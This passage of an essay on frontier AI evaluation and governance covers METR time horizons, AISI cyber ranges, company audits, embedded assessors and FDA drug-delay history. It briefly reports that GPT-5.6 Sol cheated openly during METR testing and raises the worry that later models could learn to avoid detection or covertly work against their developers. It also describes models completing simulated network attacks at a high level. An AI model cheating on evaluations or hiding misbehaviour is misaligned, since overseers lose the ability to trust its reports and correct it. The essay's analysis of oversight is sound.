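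METR next fits a logistic curve to the results, in which the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The curve is p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b), where p is the chance of success, t is the time a human takes to do the task, h is the model's 50% horizon, and b sets how steeply the chance falls.

GPT-5 had a horizon of about 137 minutes. For a task of that length, t/h is 1 and p is one half. If b were 1, a value chosen for illustration, the model would succeed 80% of the time on a 34-minute task, where t/h is about a quarter, and 20% of the time on a nine-hour task, where t/h is about 4.

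A model with an even chance of success on average can have very different chances on individual tasks. Among tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. An employer with a two-hour job for GPT-5 would still need to find out which of these groups the job falls into.

The horizon is most useful for comparing models over time. The 2025 paper found that it had doubled about every seven months since 2019, or more than tripled every year, and that growth may have sped up since 2024. According to the news summary *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026), the horizon was about two hours for OpenAI's o3 and about 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. METR added those models to its page ten months apart, so the figures imply a doubling time of just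 under four months. The forum post *METR Time Horizons* estimated a similar pace, about tenfold a year, after METR updated its tasks in early 2026. The post also predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning made up a sizeable share of spending on computing power.

The models then became too capable for the test to measure reliably. Most of the tasks behind the original calculations take people eight hours or less. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. METR can tell the public that such a model has a very long horizon, but not how long with much confidence. Its coverage also has gaps. An evaluation takes at least one to two weeks, and the May update listed GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Grok 4.3 as models without a figure.

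The tasks are also tidier than most real work because they are self-contained and a computer can usually score them. METR therefore compares the human standard to a new hire or freelancer who knows little about the project. AI performance dropped substantially when people judged the quality of the work as a whole. In another study of software fixes, maintainers rejected half of the AI-written changes that had passed automated tests.

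METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) examined fields beyond programming, including self-driving and the use of ordinary computer programs. It found similar exponential growth in other fields, but very different horizons. A 12-hour horizon in software is therefore weak evidence of the level a model has reached in, say, biology. Growth in time horizons also shows only how fast one ingredient of danger is increasing, so a reader still needs a risk model to judge what that growth could lead to.

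### Britain's trend reports and cyber ranges

AISI's first Frontier AI Trends Report, published in December 2025, covers trends in several kinds of risk. It draws on two years of research on more than 30 systems, in fields including cyber, chemistry and biology. AISI wrote it for the public as well as for policymakers and industry leaders.

Its best-known trend tracks time horizons for hacking, often with a stricter standard of 80% reliability. According to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*, AISI estimated in November 2025 that the horizon was doubling every eight months, but by February 2026 it had cut that estimate to 4.7 months. The first rate would multiply the horizon by almost three in a year, and the second by nearly six.

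Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did substantially better than the faster trend predicted. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* noted that this could be a new trend or a single jump. AISI's February estimate also capped each attempt at 2.5 million tokens, and AISI later found that raising such caps changes how fast the best models appear to improve. The evidence makes it fairly certain that hacking ability is rising quickly, but it doesn't strongly support any particular doubling time.

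AISI's cyber ranges are a more concrete example of how tests of single models can become evidence about a field. In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported that a model had completed one of these ranges for the first time. The range, "The Last Ones", simulates a 32-step attack on a company network, from scouting the network to taking it over. AISI estimates that the attack would take a human 20 hours. Claude Mythos Preview finished it in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

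AISI concluded only that the model could attack at least small, weakly defended networks once someone had given it access. AISI said it could not tell how the model would do against a well-defended network. Mythos Preview also failed to finish a second range, "Cooling Tower", which simulates an attack on industrial equipment. At that point, a sceptic could reasonably have treated Mythos Preview as a single unusual product.

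Within weeks, GPT-5.5, a model from a different company, completed the same range. According to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*, AISI inferred that the recent gains went beyond one family of models. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reported AISI's view that hacking skill increasingly emerges as a by-product of general improvements in areas such as programming and autonomy. If this is right, other developers will probably produce models with similar skills even if none of them tries to. A newer version of Mythos later completed both early ranges.

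In December, two models beat Zero Energy, a hardened network, eight months after a model had beaten a weakly defended one. Constantin reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. The models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen before in its ranges. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, said the institute had expected the range to last much longer.

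These results are strong evidence about the best models but weaker evidence about the rest of the field. Both models that solved Zero Energy came from OpenAI, and AISI said only that it expected to test other developers' models later. In the spring, models from two rival companies had passed the same test. The lack of defenders and the setup error also make it hard to say how the models would do against a real company that was monitoring its network.

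AISI compares open-weight models with closed ones to estimate how quickly such abilities spread. In mid-2026, it found that open models trailed by four to seven months on cyber tasks, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. If the newer gap also applied to the jump in April, attackers might have gained access to an equally capable open model between August and November. AISI cautioned that its figures do not predict whether open models will match that jump. Such an estimate could still help a hospital or a water company decide how soon to improve its defences, whereas a certificate for one closed model would not.

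### The International AI Safety Report

The International AI Safety Report reviews existing research instead of running new tests. It grew out of the UK's 2023 AI summit, and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs it. AISI coordinated an interim edition, published in May 2024, that covered AI progress, risks and disagreements among experts. Full editions followed in January 2025 and February 2026.

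Independent experts write the report, which reviews research on what general-purpose AI can do, what harm it might cause and how people can reduce that harm. A panel of representatives from about 30 countries and several international organisations comments on the drafts, but the writers control the content. The report does not recommend particular policies. In these respects it resembles the large scientific assessments of climate change that governments use.

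Because so many experts and governments take part, a minister cannot easily dismiss the report as the opinion of one company or campaign group. It also records disagreements, which shows readers where the evidence is weak. But a review on this scale is slow, and AI changes quickly. The February 2026 edition came out two months before a model first beat an AISI range. The report also relies largely on published evidence, so it contains much less information than METR's pilot about what companies are doing with unreleased models.

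### Why a warning needs less proof than a certificate

Certifiers have to show that a model will not do serious harm under the conditions of its release. Evaluators may need to show only that something dangerous is possible in order to issue a warning. Mythos Preview succeeded in three of ten attempts, which was enough for AISI to tell organisations that AI could now carry out a certain kind of attack. If it had failed all ten, a certifier could not have concluded that it was incapable of the attack, because a model with a true success rate of 25% fails ten independent attempts in a row about 6% of the time. Better prompts or more computing power might also have raised the success rate.

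Evaluators can also exaggerate a danger, for instance by testing on a network that is too easy to attack, so a warning has to describe the test conditions. Public assessments also lose some of their advantage over certificates when they include reassurance. METR's finding that agents could not have hidden a large unauthorised operation is a claim about what models cannot do, so it needs much the same kind of evidence as a certificate.

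Public assessments can also cover models that companies never submit for approval. METR's pilot, for example, examined the strongest internal models. But METR's time-horizon page covers only public models, and evaluators can report on a hidden model only if its developer gives them access or someone leaks the information.

The democratic argument for informing the public is that when certifiers pass a model, they decide how much risk is acceptable, including for people who never use it. Barnes told 80,000 Hours that she would expect the world in general to agree that getting the benefits of AI sooner is not worth even a 1% chance of destroying civilisation. Others might accept some risk for faster progress in medicine. Evaluators have no special expertise in choosing between these views. They can estimate the risk and explain their uncertainty so that voters and legislators can decide what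 to do, though they may not act.

METR's president, Chris Painter, made a related point in September 2026 at a US Senate subcommittee hearing on attacks by AI agents. He said policymakers need reliable facts about what people have observed AI systems do (Painter, 2026, *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*).

Public evidence may also have to come before certification. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argued that companies' claims about loss of control are too vague to verify, and that there are no settled methods for measuring the danger. Cotra therefore thinks outside investigators should concentrate on producing evidence and publish as much of it as they can. Companies could then copy their competitors' successful safety methods, which they rarely learn about in private because of legal and social obstacles. Scientists outside the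 industry, who have less to gain than company employees from moving fast, could help write future standards.

Cotra's other reason is that readers could judge the evaluators. If evaluators publish only their verdicts, readers can't easily tell a careful evaluator from one that is friendly to the developer. METR explained its methods in an appendix to its report on the Hugging Face attack, though it did not share its prompts or code. Cotra, who worked on the report, thinks a careful reader can interpret the findings about as well as she can. Her argument is compatible with certifying models later, once scientists have agreed on what to measure.

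This case depends on evidence reaching the public, and companies still control much of it. In October 2026 METR published a review of part of Anthropic's internal risk report. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclosed in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that they relied entirely on that report and that Anthropic had the right to redact their review or veto its publication. Anthropic asked for no redactions, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. They expected different terms in future. But if Anthropic had used its veto, the public might never have learned what METR thought of the report.

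## The case for assessing companies instead of models

Some researchers think outsiders should usually examine AI one company at a time. METR did this in October 2026, when it reviewed part of Anthropic's report on the risks from Anthropic's own models and how the company uses them. A company-level assessment covers a developer's models, safeguards, internal AI use and decisions together. Supporters argue that many serious failures would come from how a company stores, uses and supervises its models, and that testers cannot learn much about this from a finished model.

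### Laws that apply to particular models

*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025) presents the legal version of the argument. In this paper for the Carnegie Endowment, Dean Ball, a policy analyst, and Ketan Ramakrishnan, who teaches law at Yale, object to laws that cover a developer only once one of its models has a certain property.

Their main example is SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in September 2024. It would have applied to models trained with more than 10^26 floating-point operations, which are basic mathematical steps. An amendment narrowed this to models whose training computing power cost at least $100 million. Developers of these models would have had to submit plans for preventing mass casualties or damage above $500 million.

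Nobody had shown that models become dangerous at 10^26 operations. Supporters of the bill mostly defended the figure as a rough way to cover the next generation of models. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that laws often need rough measures, but they think this one was already failing. Shortly after the veto, OpenAI released o1, which gets better answers by using more computing power on each question. A much smaller version, o1-mini, beat many frontier models at mathematics and coding, although its training almost certainly used less computing power than the threshold.

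Training compute is also hard to count. Suppose a training run fails after 4 × 10^25 operations. The company goes back to a copy it saved at 2 × 10^25 and finishes the model with another 7 × 10^25. The company has used 1.1 × 10^26 operations, which is over the limit, but only 9 × 10^25 of them contributed to the finished model. Lawmakers would have to decide which figure counts, and whether to include computing power used to generate training data. Different states might answer differently, and companies would have a reason to design their training around the rules.

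A law could instead apply when a model shows a dangerous property, such as a strong tendency to deceive. Ball and Ramakrishnan think such a law would give developers a reason not to look for the property. Experts also disagree about which properties are dangerous and how to measure them. Ball and Ramakrishnan see helping to settle such questions as one of the main purposes of regulation, but a law could not help if it applied to no one until those questions were settled.

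Some dangers do not come from the properties of any one model. A foreign government might steal a training method from a careless developer and use it to build a powerful model. A company might quietly abolish the committee that was supposed to prevent such thefts. Ball and Ramakrishnan also imagine a developer with two models, a very capable agent with no dangerous knowledge of biology and a weak model that has such knowledge. Each might pass a test alone, but someone with access to both could do serious harm.

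### Choosing companies by what they spend

Ball and Ramakrishnan propose that the law should cover developers based on the kind of company they are. Their sample wording applies to anyone who spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research and development in the previous year, or plans to in the current one. A threshold this high would exclude start-ups and let a small regulator concentrate on a few companies. In 2025 they estimated that between five and ten American companies were at the frontier.

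They do not say how strict the duties should be. A mild law might require only disclosure. A stricter one might require a chief risk officer who reports to the board, or independent auditors for the riskiest decisions. The strictest laws could have inspectors supervise AI companies as closely as they supervise nuclear power plants.

Under a disclosure rule based on companies instead of models, a company would report at regular intervals on any major new capabilities or dangerous tendencies it had found, and on the tests and precautions it had used. Between reports, it would also disclose any big decisions. Nobody would have to decide whether an update was large enough to count as a new model, which would be a constant problem with developers who release several versions within a few months.

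Ball and Ramakrishnan think frontier AI is closer to banking than to medicine, because attackers keep finding new ways to misuse or manipulate a model and the developer has to keep responding. It makes sense to examine a pill itself because nothing a company does after shipping it normally makes it more dangerous. But a bank can make a safe product risky overnight through a failure in its own procedures. The comparison with banking fits models that companies run on their own computers. A model with published parameters is more like a pill, since its developer can do little about it after release.

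One objection is that companies would use accounting to evade the rule. A developer that spends $1.8 billion might split the work between two subsidiaries that spend $900 million each. Ball and Ramakrishnan answer that banking and labour law already let regulators treat companies under common control as one, and that evasion would be obvious in such a small industry.

Ball and Ramakrishnan find it harder to answer the objection that the rule would miss dangerous models from smaller developers. If models well behind the frontier could help people make biological weapons, supervising the biggest spenders would not be enough. The two admit that they have no very good answer, though they think the largest developers would still need special rules. The objection is more pressing than it was in 2025 because AISI has found that open-weight models trail closed ones by only four to seven months on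 cyber tasks. The spending threshold may also become outdated, because a developer whose AI does much of its research could reach the frontier for less money.

### What an audit of a company would examine

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, January 2026) describes how outsiders might assess a company. It defines an audit as checking a developer's claims about safety and security, and judging its systems and practices against relevant standards, using deep access to non-public information. The audit would cover misuse, unintended behaviour by AI systems, information security, and social harms such as addiction to AI.

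The main argument for examining the whole organisation is that people can draw a wrong conclusion about a company from a correct finding about one of its parts. A test showing that a model refuses to help with cyberattacks cannot show whether employees use a version without those refusals, who can copy the parameters, or whether managers act on warnings. Apollo Research similarly argued in September 2026 that many risks depend as much on a company's procedures and controls as on the model.

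Testers sometimes need to know about the company even to interpret a model's behaviour. When METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, the model cheated often and fairly openly. METR found this partly reassuring, because it suggested OpenAI would notice worse behaviour too. If later models seemed better behaved, METR would worry that they had learned to avoid detection. It said testers could not settle this without deep access to the company's internal systems.

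Brundage and colleagues sort audits into four AI Assurance Levels by how much confidence a reader can place in them. At AAL-1, the auditor relies heavily on information from the company and can mostly draw conclusions only about a particular system. This was the best existing practice when they wrote, and they recommend it as a minimum for frontier AI. At AAL-2, the auditor sees more non-public information, relies less on the company's claims and looks at risks across the organisation. Brundage and colleagues want the leading developers to reach this level soon.

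Auditors cannot yet carry out audits at the top two levels, AAL-3 and AAL-4. At both levels, they would take very little for granted when examining the company's systems and procedures, and at AAL-4 they would be able to rule out any serious deception by the company. An auditor might need to interview staff and see the inner workings of models, records of training and of management decisions, and how the company divides up its computing power. The access would grow with the level of assurance and the scope of the audit. A few auditors might read the most sensitive material on site under a strict confidentiality agreement.

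An audit can go out of date within days, so the auditor would state the assumptions behind each conclusion and automatically withdraw the conclusion once an important assumption no longer held. The auditor would thoroughly review slow-changing things, such as safety culture, from time to time. A new release or a serious incident would prompt an extra review.

The paper has dozens of co-authors, including Ball, Ramakrishnan and staff of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, another evaluation group. They have a lot of relevant experience, but some of these organisations would gain work and influence if auditing became standard.

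### The comparison with bank examiners

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, cited banking as a precedent in September 2026, when he committed the company to hosting outside evaluators. American bank regulators keep teams of examiners at the largest banks all year. The examiners read internal reports and loan files, check how the bank measures its risks, and question managers. They judge the quality of the management as well as the state of the accounts. They tell the bank to fix any problems they find, and their agency can fine the bank or limit its business if it doesn't.

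The examiners see problems develop that someone visiting once before a product launch would miss. An evaluator inside an AI company could similarly follow a training run from the start, or learn that staff had started using a new model for sensitive work.

Banking also shows that access alone does not ensure that problems get fixed. After Silicon Valley Bank failed in 2023, the Federal Reserve concluded that its supervisors had found weaknesses at the bank but had not made it fix them fast enough. Those supervisors had legal powers that no evaluator at an AI company has. Bank examiners also keep most of their findings confidential, so bank-style supervision does little by itself to inform the public.

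### Anthropic's Risk Reports and METR's reviews

Anthropic publishes periodic Risk Reports on how dangerous it judges its models to be, given its safeguards. The August 2026 edition describes conditions on 15 July. It is organised by type of risk and covers capabilities, behaviour and protective measures, according to Mowshowitz in *Anthropic Risk Report*. It also includes Model 2, an unreleased system that a regulator looking only at releases would not have seen. Model 2 scored 62.8% on a test of how well AI can substitute for Anthropic's researchers, compared with 54.8% for Claude Mythos Preview.

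In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitments to pause development unilaterally, so a worrying Risk Report would not by itself oblige it to stop. ARI, an American advocacy group, says that in the past two years all three leading developers have retreated from their safety promises or found ways around them, and that no outside standard prevented this.

METR has reviewed these reports since 2025. For its first review, it saw internal documents, received written answers to its questions and interviewed key employees. In February 2026 Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 or weaker models automating research, but METR (2026) replied in May that the report did not adequately support this.

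METR's reviewers agreed with Anthropic in November that catastrophic risk from the July models was low. But they thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research (METR, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, 2026).

That disagreement was partly about how much AI had sped up Anthropic's research. In the public version of the August report, Anthropic wrote that the speedup was substantial but less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a less certain private version, in which Anthropic's central estimate was just under two. Anthropic considered a figure above two plausible, though it thought its estimate was more likely too high than too low. METR calculated from the private figures that one of the company's indicators implied a factor of 1.97. People who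 read only the public report could not have known how close Anthropic was to the threshold of two.

METR also studied how fast Anthropic was improving its models. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about 15 interviews and examined data on computing power, staff numbers and AI use. They concluded that on well-specified tasks, Anthropic's models were probably improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. METR guessed that AI itself accounted for most of the speed-up, perhaps 80%.

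This estimate may be one of the more important facts about AI risk in 2026, and no test of a single model could have produced it. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The company said it wanted to withhold information that could help other developers move faster. That concern is reasonable, since publishing the evidence could speed up the race that worries the evaluators, but removing it means the public largely has to trust METR's judgement.

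### Evaluators inside the companies

In October 2026 Anthropic announced that METR staff had begun to receive "employee-like" access. The company wants outsiders to understand its systems nearly as well as it does. *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that Anthropic cannot publish everything itself because some of the information would help criminals or competitors. The biosecurity group SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture are also working with Anthropic as evaluators.

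Сизов (2026) reported in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* that six METR researchers have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk-assessment teams. Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to them as they would to colleagues. Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes under this arrangement, but it can redact information in categories agreed in advance, such as customer data, legal advice and details of model design. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

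OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised employee-like access in September as well. The programme in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which the company announced on 16 November, is narrower. It has four assessors with separate assignments:

- Apollo Research has a team of six working at OpenAI for four months. They are investigating whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether anyone would notice.
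- METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far. It also has a preliminary agreement to assess OpenAI's monitoring.
- Transluce will spend six weeks judging how well OpenAI's own alignment tests detect problems such as deception.
- Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of AI models, will help to monitor and debug training runs.

Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, and Mowshowitz (2026) thinks Goodfire's role looks a lot like contract work (*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*).

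The table compares two of these arrangements with a resident examiner's arrangement at a large American national bank. The terms for OpenAI come from Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

| | Bank examiner | METR at Anthropic | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the assessor? | A government agency | Anthropic | OpenAI, which also approves the individual staff |
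| Who pays? | The agency, from compulsory fees on banks | METR takes no payment but uses free tokens | Transluce takes no payment; OpenAI covers computing costs and equipment |
| What can the assessor see? | Any of the bank's records, by law | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk assessors see | Selected models, tests and documents; OpenAI decides on further requests |
| Who controls publication? | The agency, which keeps most findings confidential | METR, subject to redactions in agreed categories | Transluce, subject to redactions and a ban on results about internal-only models |
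| Can the assessor force a change? | Yes, through the agency | No | No, but it can complain to a board committee |

Developers can also affect when findings appear. In September, OpenAI published principles for outside assessors that include time for the company to fix problems before publication, according to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026). A short delay is sensible if the finding would help an attacker, but harder to justify if customers or legislators need the finding before a launch.

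Apollo Research also faces limits on its conversations with OpenAI employees. It can publish what it learns from them only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so. Employees who are not on an approved list can contact the assessors, but the assessors must tell OpenAI before discussing anything substantive.

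Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, said in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that employees "help you find your blind spots". She also objected that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for this work exist yet and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors. Transluce, one of the assessors, says its access is not comparable to an employee's and hopes for a broader assessment in early 2027.

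### Whether an audit can serve both purposes

An audit of a company can end in a verdict, like an accountant's opinion, or in a report to the public. Supporters can therefore argue, with some justification, that auditing companies combines the benefits of certification and public information. METR (2025), for example, planned industry-wide assessments that combine assessments of individual companies. A regulator could use much of the same evidence to decide whether a company may continue a training run.

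The two uses still require different things from the company. A regulator can reach a verdict on confidential evidence, and companies will probably show auditors more if they expect it to stay confidential. The public needs to see at least some of the evidence to judge a warning. Brundage and colleagues think publication alone cannot create well-founded trust, because many details are rightly confidential and take an expert to interpret. Cotra wants investigators to publish as much as they can so that readers can check their reasoning. An auditor with one agreement and a few months of access often cannot meet both the regulator's needs and the public's.

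Under Transluce's terms, a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full findings, which could help it decide whether OpenAI's tests are good enough. The public version cannot include results on models that OpenAI uses only internally, although these are among the systems outsiders know least about.

A verdict on a company is also harder to act on than a verdict on a model. A regulator can refuse to approve one model while the company keeps selling the others. If a whole company fails its audit, the regulator needs intermediate penalties, such as a limit on internal use or a deadline for better security, because few governments would close a major developer over a poor report. Somebody also still has to combine the results to inform the public about overall danger. Readers could not work out the combined risk from four companies by reading four favourable audits, and they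 would learn nothing about a developer that nobody audited.

### Assessors who need the company's consent

The most serious objection to current practice is that companies can choose their assessors and withdraw their access. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR is not a meaningful check because it has too few staff and Anthropic can take away any authority it has. He also doubts METR's independence. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges thinks many METR employees could not audit Anthropic under the rules for accountants.

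OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion in METR's June evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol that depended on non-public information. The two had an informal understanding that OpenAI would check only for confidential material, and METR did not change its conclusions. METR still told readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight".

METR's criticisms of Anthropic's reports are evidence against the charge that friendly assessors will say whatever the company wants. METR's right to reveal that Anthropic had removed evidence also helps, because heavy redaction now invites suspicion. But none of these disputes has done a developer much harm. In November, METR and Anthropic disagreed about a threshold but agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low. Nobody has yet seen what happens when an embedded assessor wants to announce, days before a major launch, that a company is putting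 the public in serious danger.

Assessors who refuse payment from a company avoid one source of pressure, but they still depend on the company for access and lose much of their influence if they lose that access. Brundage and colleagues therefore want standard contracts, so that developers cannot shop around for a lenient auditor, and a waiting period before people move between auditing and industry jobs. They also propose a body that oversees auditors and can revoke their accreditation. Governments could encourage companies to take part by requiring audits of their own AI suppliers, and some bills would make audits compulsory.

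Another possibility is a self-regulatory organisation like those in finance, where an industry body makes rules under a government supervisor. An article in Lawfare describes a version that every frontier developer would have to join, so a developer could no longer escape scrutiny by ending a contract. The organisation's rules would have the force of law, and members could appeal to the supervisor and then to the federal courts. Developers might still help write the rules, however, and critics fear that the largest companies would end up controlling the organisation.

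## The objections that evaluations excuse dangerous work and that approval delays useful models

The outside assessors now working at Anthropic and OpenAI cannot force either company to change anything. Some people who fear that AI could cause human extinction think this makes safety evaluations worse than useless, because a company can point to its testers and carry on as before. Other critics object to letting a regulator stop a release, because people would have to wait for useful models.

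### Testers who cannot stop a release

Critics in the first group want governments to prohibit superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at almost everything. Evaluations are meant to find dangerous models so that somebody will hold them back, but this works only if the law requires outside tests and makes companies act on a bad result. Apollo Research listed both conditions among the assumptions behind its work. The critics said that no such law existed and that they knew of no outside evaluation that had forced a company to block, postpone or restrict a model.

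The events of 2026 have changed this only a little. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra on its own judgement, and the US government could only ask the company to release GPT-5.6 in stages. Beth Barnes of METR has said she would not call her group's early work meaningful oversight, partly because under its confidentiality agreements METR had no formal permission to alert anyone.

The critics mainly argue that a company should have to prove that its research will not kill everyone, because experts disagree widely about how likely extinction is, when the most dangerous systems might arrive and how to make them safe. In practice, evaluators instead let the company proceed unless somebody shows that a particular system is dangerous, although they admit that their tests cannot show that a system is safe.

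Suppose a company gives outside testers two weeks with each new model, and they find nothing alarming in ten models in a row. The company can truthfully tell legislators that independent experts examined all ten. A legislator who hears this will probably worry less, even though nobody has shown that any of the ten was safe.

The critics also think evaluators draw money and talent away from campaigns for binding limits. Evaluators seldom mention extinction in public, and outsiders may take their silence as a sign that the situation is not urgent. Evaluators also depend on companies for access, so they have a reason to avoid confronting them. The critics conclude that governments should limit dangerous development first, and that tests could then help enforce the limits.

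### Replies from the evaluators' side

Defenders of evaluators point out that the European Union, California and New York have all passed AI laws, and that the EU's code of practice calls for outside evaluations. The critics can fairly call these laws too weak, but that is a smaller complaint than saying there are none.

Defenders also deny that evaluators moved the burden of proof. In countries such as the United States and Britain, an activity is generally legal until legislators forbid it, so anyone who wants a new law already has to make the case for it. Evaluators supply some of the evidence and develop methods that a law would need. Legislators can more easily require companies to undergo existing tests than set up an agency and hope that it invents some.

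The history of drug law partly supports this reply, because Congress shifted the burden onto drug makers in stages. The review it introduced in 1938 was still weak. According to Seidman, in *Protection or Overprotection in Drug Regulation?*, a drug could go on sale unless the FDA rejected the application within 60 days. The agency could not demand proof that a drug worked, and almost nobody supervised trials on patients. Congress closed these gaps in 1962.

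Frances Kelsey, an FDA medical officer, kept thalidomide off the American market under the weaker 1938 law by objecting that the drug had not been adequately tested. This is good evidence that an agency with limited powers can still prevent a disaster. But about 20,000 Americans received the drug in loosely run trials, and ten babies were born with deformities as a result.

The same history also supports the critics, because Congress passed the stronger laws only after disasters. A country can recover from a poisonous medicine and write a better law, but it might not get that chance after losing control of a very powerful AI system. The defenders make a good case that evaluators are useful to future regulators. Their answer to the worry about false reassurance is weaker, because a company can quote a clean test result whatever the testers intended. Evaluators can reduce that risk by stating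 prominently how long they had to test the model, what they could not examine and why finding nothing does not show that it is safe.

### Lives lost while a drug waits

The second group of critics became more vocal after Kevin Hassett, director of the White House's National Economic Council, said the Trump administration might allow advanced models to be released only once they were "proven safe", like a drug. *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* argues that copying the FDA would repeat its most harmful mistakes across the whole economy. AI can help doctors read scans, speed up drug discovery and find weaknesses in software, so delaying a model could deprive people in many fields of its benefits.

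The essay's main example is beta blockers, which treat heart disease and high blood pressure. The FDA approved the first of them, propranolol, in 1968, three years after it became available in Europe, and did not approve it for high blood pressure until 1978. According to the essay, experts estimate that beta-blocker delays caused thousands of deaths a year, and broader estimates of deaths from FDA delays run to tens of thousands per decade. These figures come from a long dispute among economists and doctors.

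The economist Sam Peltzman began the dispute in 1973 with a study of the 1962 law. He used data from before the law to predict how many new drugs companies would have introduced without it, then compared the prediction with what happened. *Peltzman Revisited* (Mulligan, 2021) reports Peltzman's estimate that the law cut the number of new drugs from 41 a year to 16.

Having fewer new drugs would not hurt patients if the missing ones did not work. Peltzman reasoned that if companies had been fooling doctors, demand for a new drug would have fallen as doctors learned that it did not work. He found little such decline, before or after 1962. He estimated that patients gained about $100 million a year by avoiding useless drugs but lost $350 million to $450 million through less innovation, information and competition. The net effect was like a 5% to 10% tax on consumers' medicines.

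Peltzman's method attributed the whole shortfall to the law. Yet companies might have introduced fewer drugs anyway, because they had already made the easier discoveries or because thalidomide had frightened them. Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas, in *Estimating the Effects of Regulation on Innovation*, tried to separate these causes by comparing the United States with Britain, which shared the scientific difficulties and the shock of thalidomide but tightened its rules much less in the 1960s.

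Between 1960–61 and 1966–70, the number of new drugs per dollar of research fell about sixfold in the United States and threefold in Britain. If Britain's decline shows what would have happened anyway, American regulation roughly doubled the cost of a new drug. In the economists' fuller models, regulation multiplied the cost by between 1.8 and 2.3, which accounted for more than a third of the total rise. This comparison is better evidence than Peltzman's that regulation slowed innovation, but it also suggests that he overstated the effect.

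William Wardell, a pharmacologist, studied which medicines patients could get. The Cato Institute's *Rx More Regulation or Better Therapies* gives his team's later count of new drugs in nine areas of medicine from 1962 to 1979. Three to four times as many had become available only in Britain as had become available only in the United States.

FDA officials told a Senate hearing in 1973 that they knew of no important foreign drug "known to be safe and effective" that lacked an American alternative. As Seidman observed, this was nearly true by definition, because the FDA was unlikely to call a drug safe and effective until it had enough evidence to approve it. In 1974 the head of the agency's drugs bureau retracted its earlier statements about the lag. The FDA had approved no new cardiovascular drugs between 1968 and 1972, largely because one sceptical official could block them.

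### Where "tens of thousands" comes from

The figure of tens of thousands of lives per decade probably comes from Gieringer (1985), *The Safety and Efficacy of New Drug Approval*. Gieringer estimated how far new drugs had reduced American death rates between 1950 and 1977, relying partly on the judgement of medical experts. He inferred that delaying all such drugs by one year would cause 32,000 to 76,000 deaths per decade. The FDA then took 8 to 19 months to approve important drugs, so he estimated that its reviews caused 21,000 to 120,000 deaths per decade. He also estimated that American caution prevented 5,000 to 10,000 deaths and serious injuries per decade.

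Gieringer's two figures have different baselines, so the enormous gap between them can mislead. He counted the whole review as delay, as if the alternative were no review at all, but he measured the benefits against other developed countries, which also regulated drugs. Without any reviews, there might have been many more drug disasters like thalidomide, and his figure for harm prevented leaves those out.

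Gieringer also assumed that patients would have benefited from each drug as soon as it was approved, although he noted that doctors underused high blood pressure drugs for more than a decade after the first ones appeared. He called his estimates rough. They suggest that delay can kill many people, but we can't be very confident about how many.

The beta-blocker estimate has a firmer basis. In 1981 the FDA approved timolol, a newer beta blocker, to prevent second heart attacks, seven months after a study showed that it worked. The agency estimated that timolol could save 6,500 to 10,000 lives a year, which implies about 4,000 to 5,800 deaths during those seven months. Gieringer counted from earlier evidence in 1974 and got 45,000 to 70,000 deaths. But propranolol was already on sale, and doctors could legally have prescribed it for the same purpose, though many were reluctant to without FDA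 approval. Some of the deaths were therefore due to doctors' habits as well as the FDA's caution.

### Faster reviews since 1992

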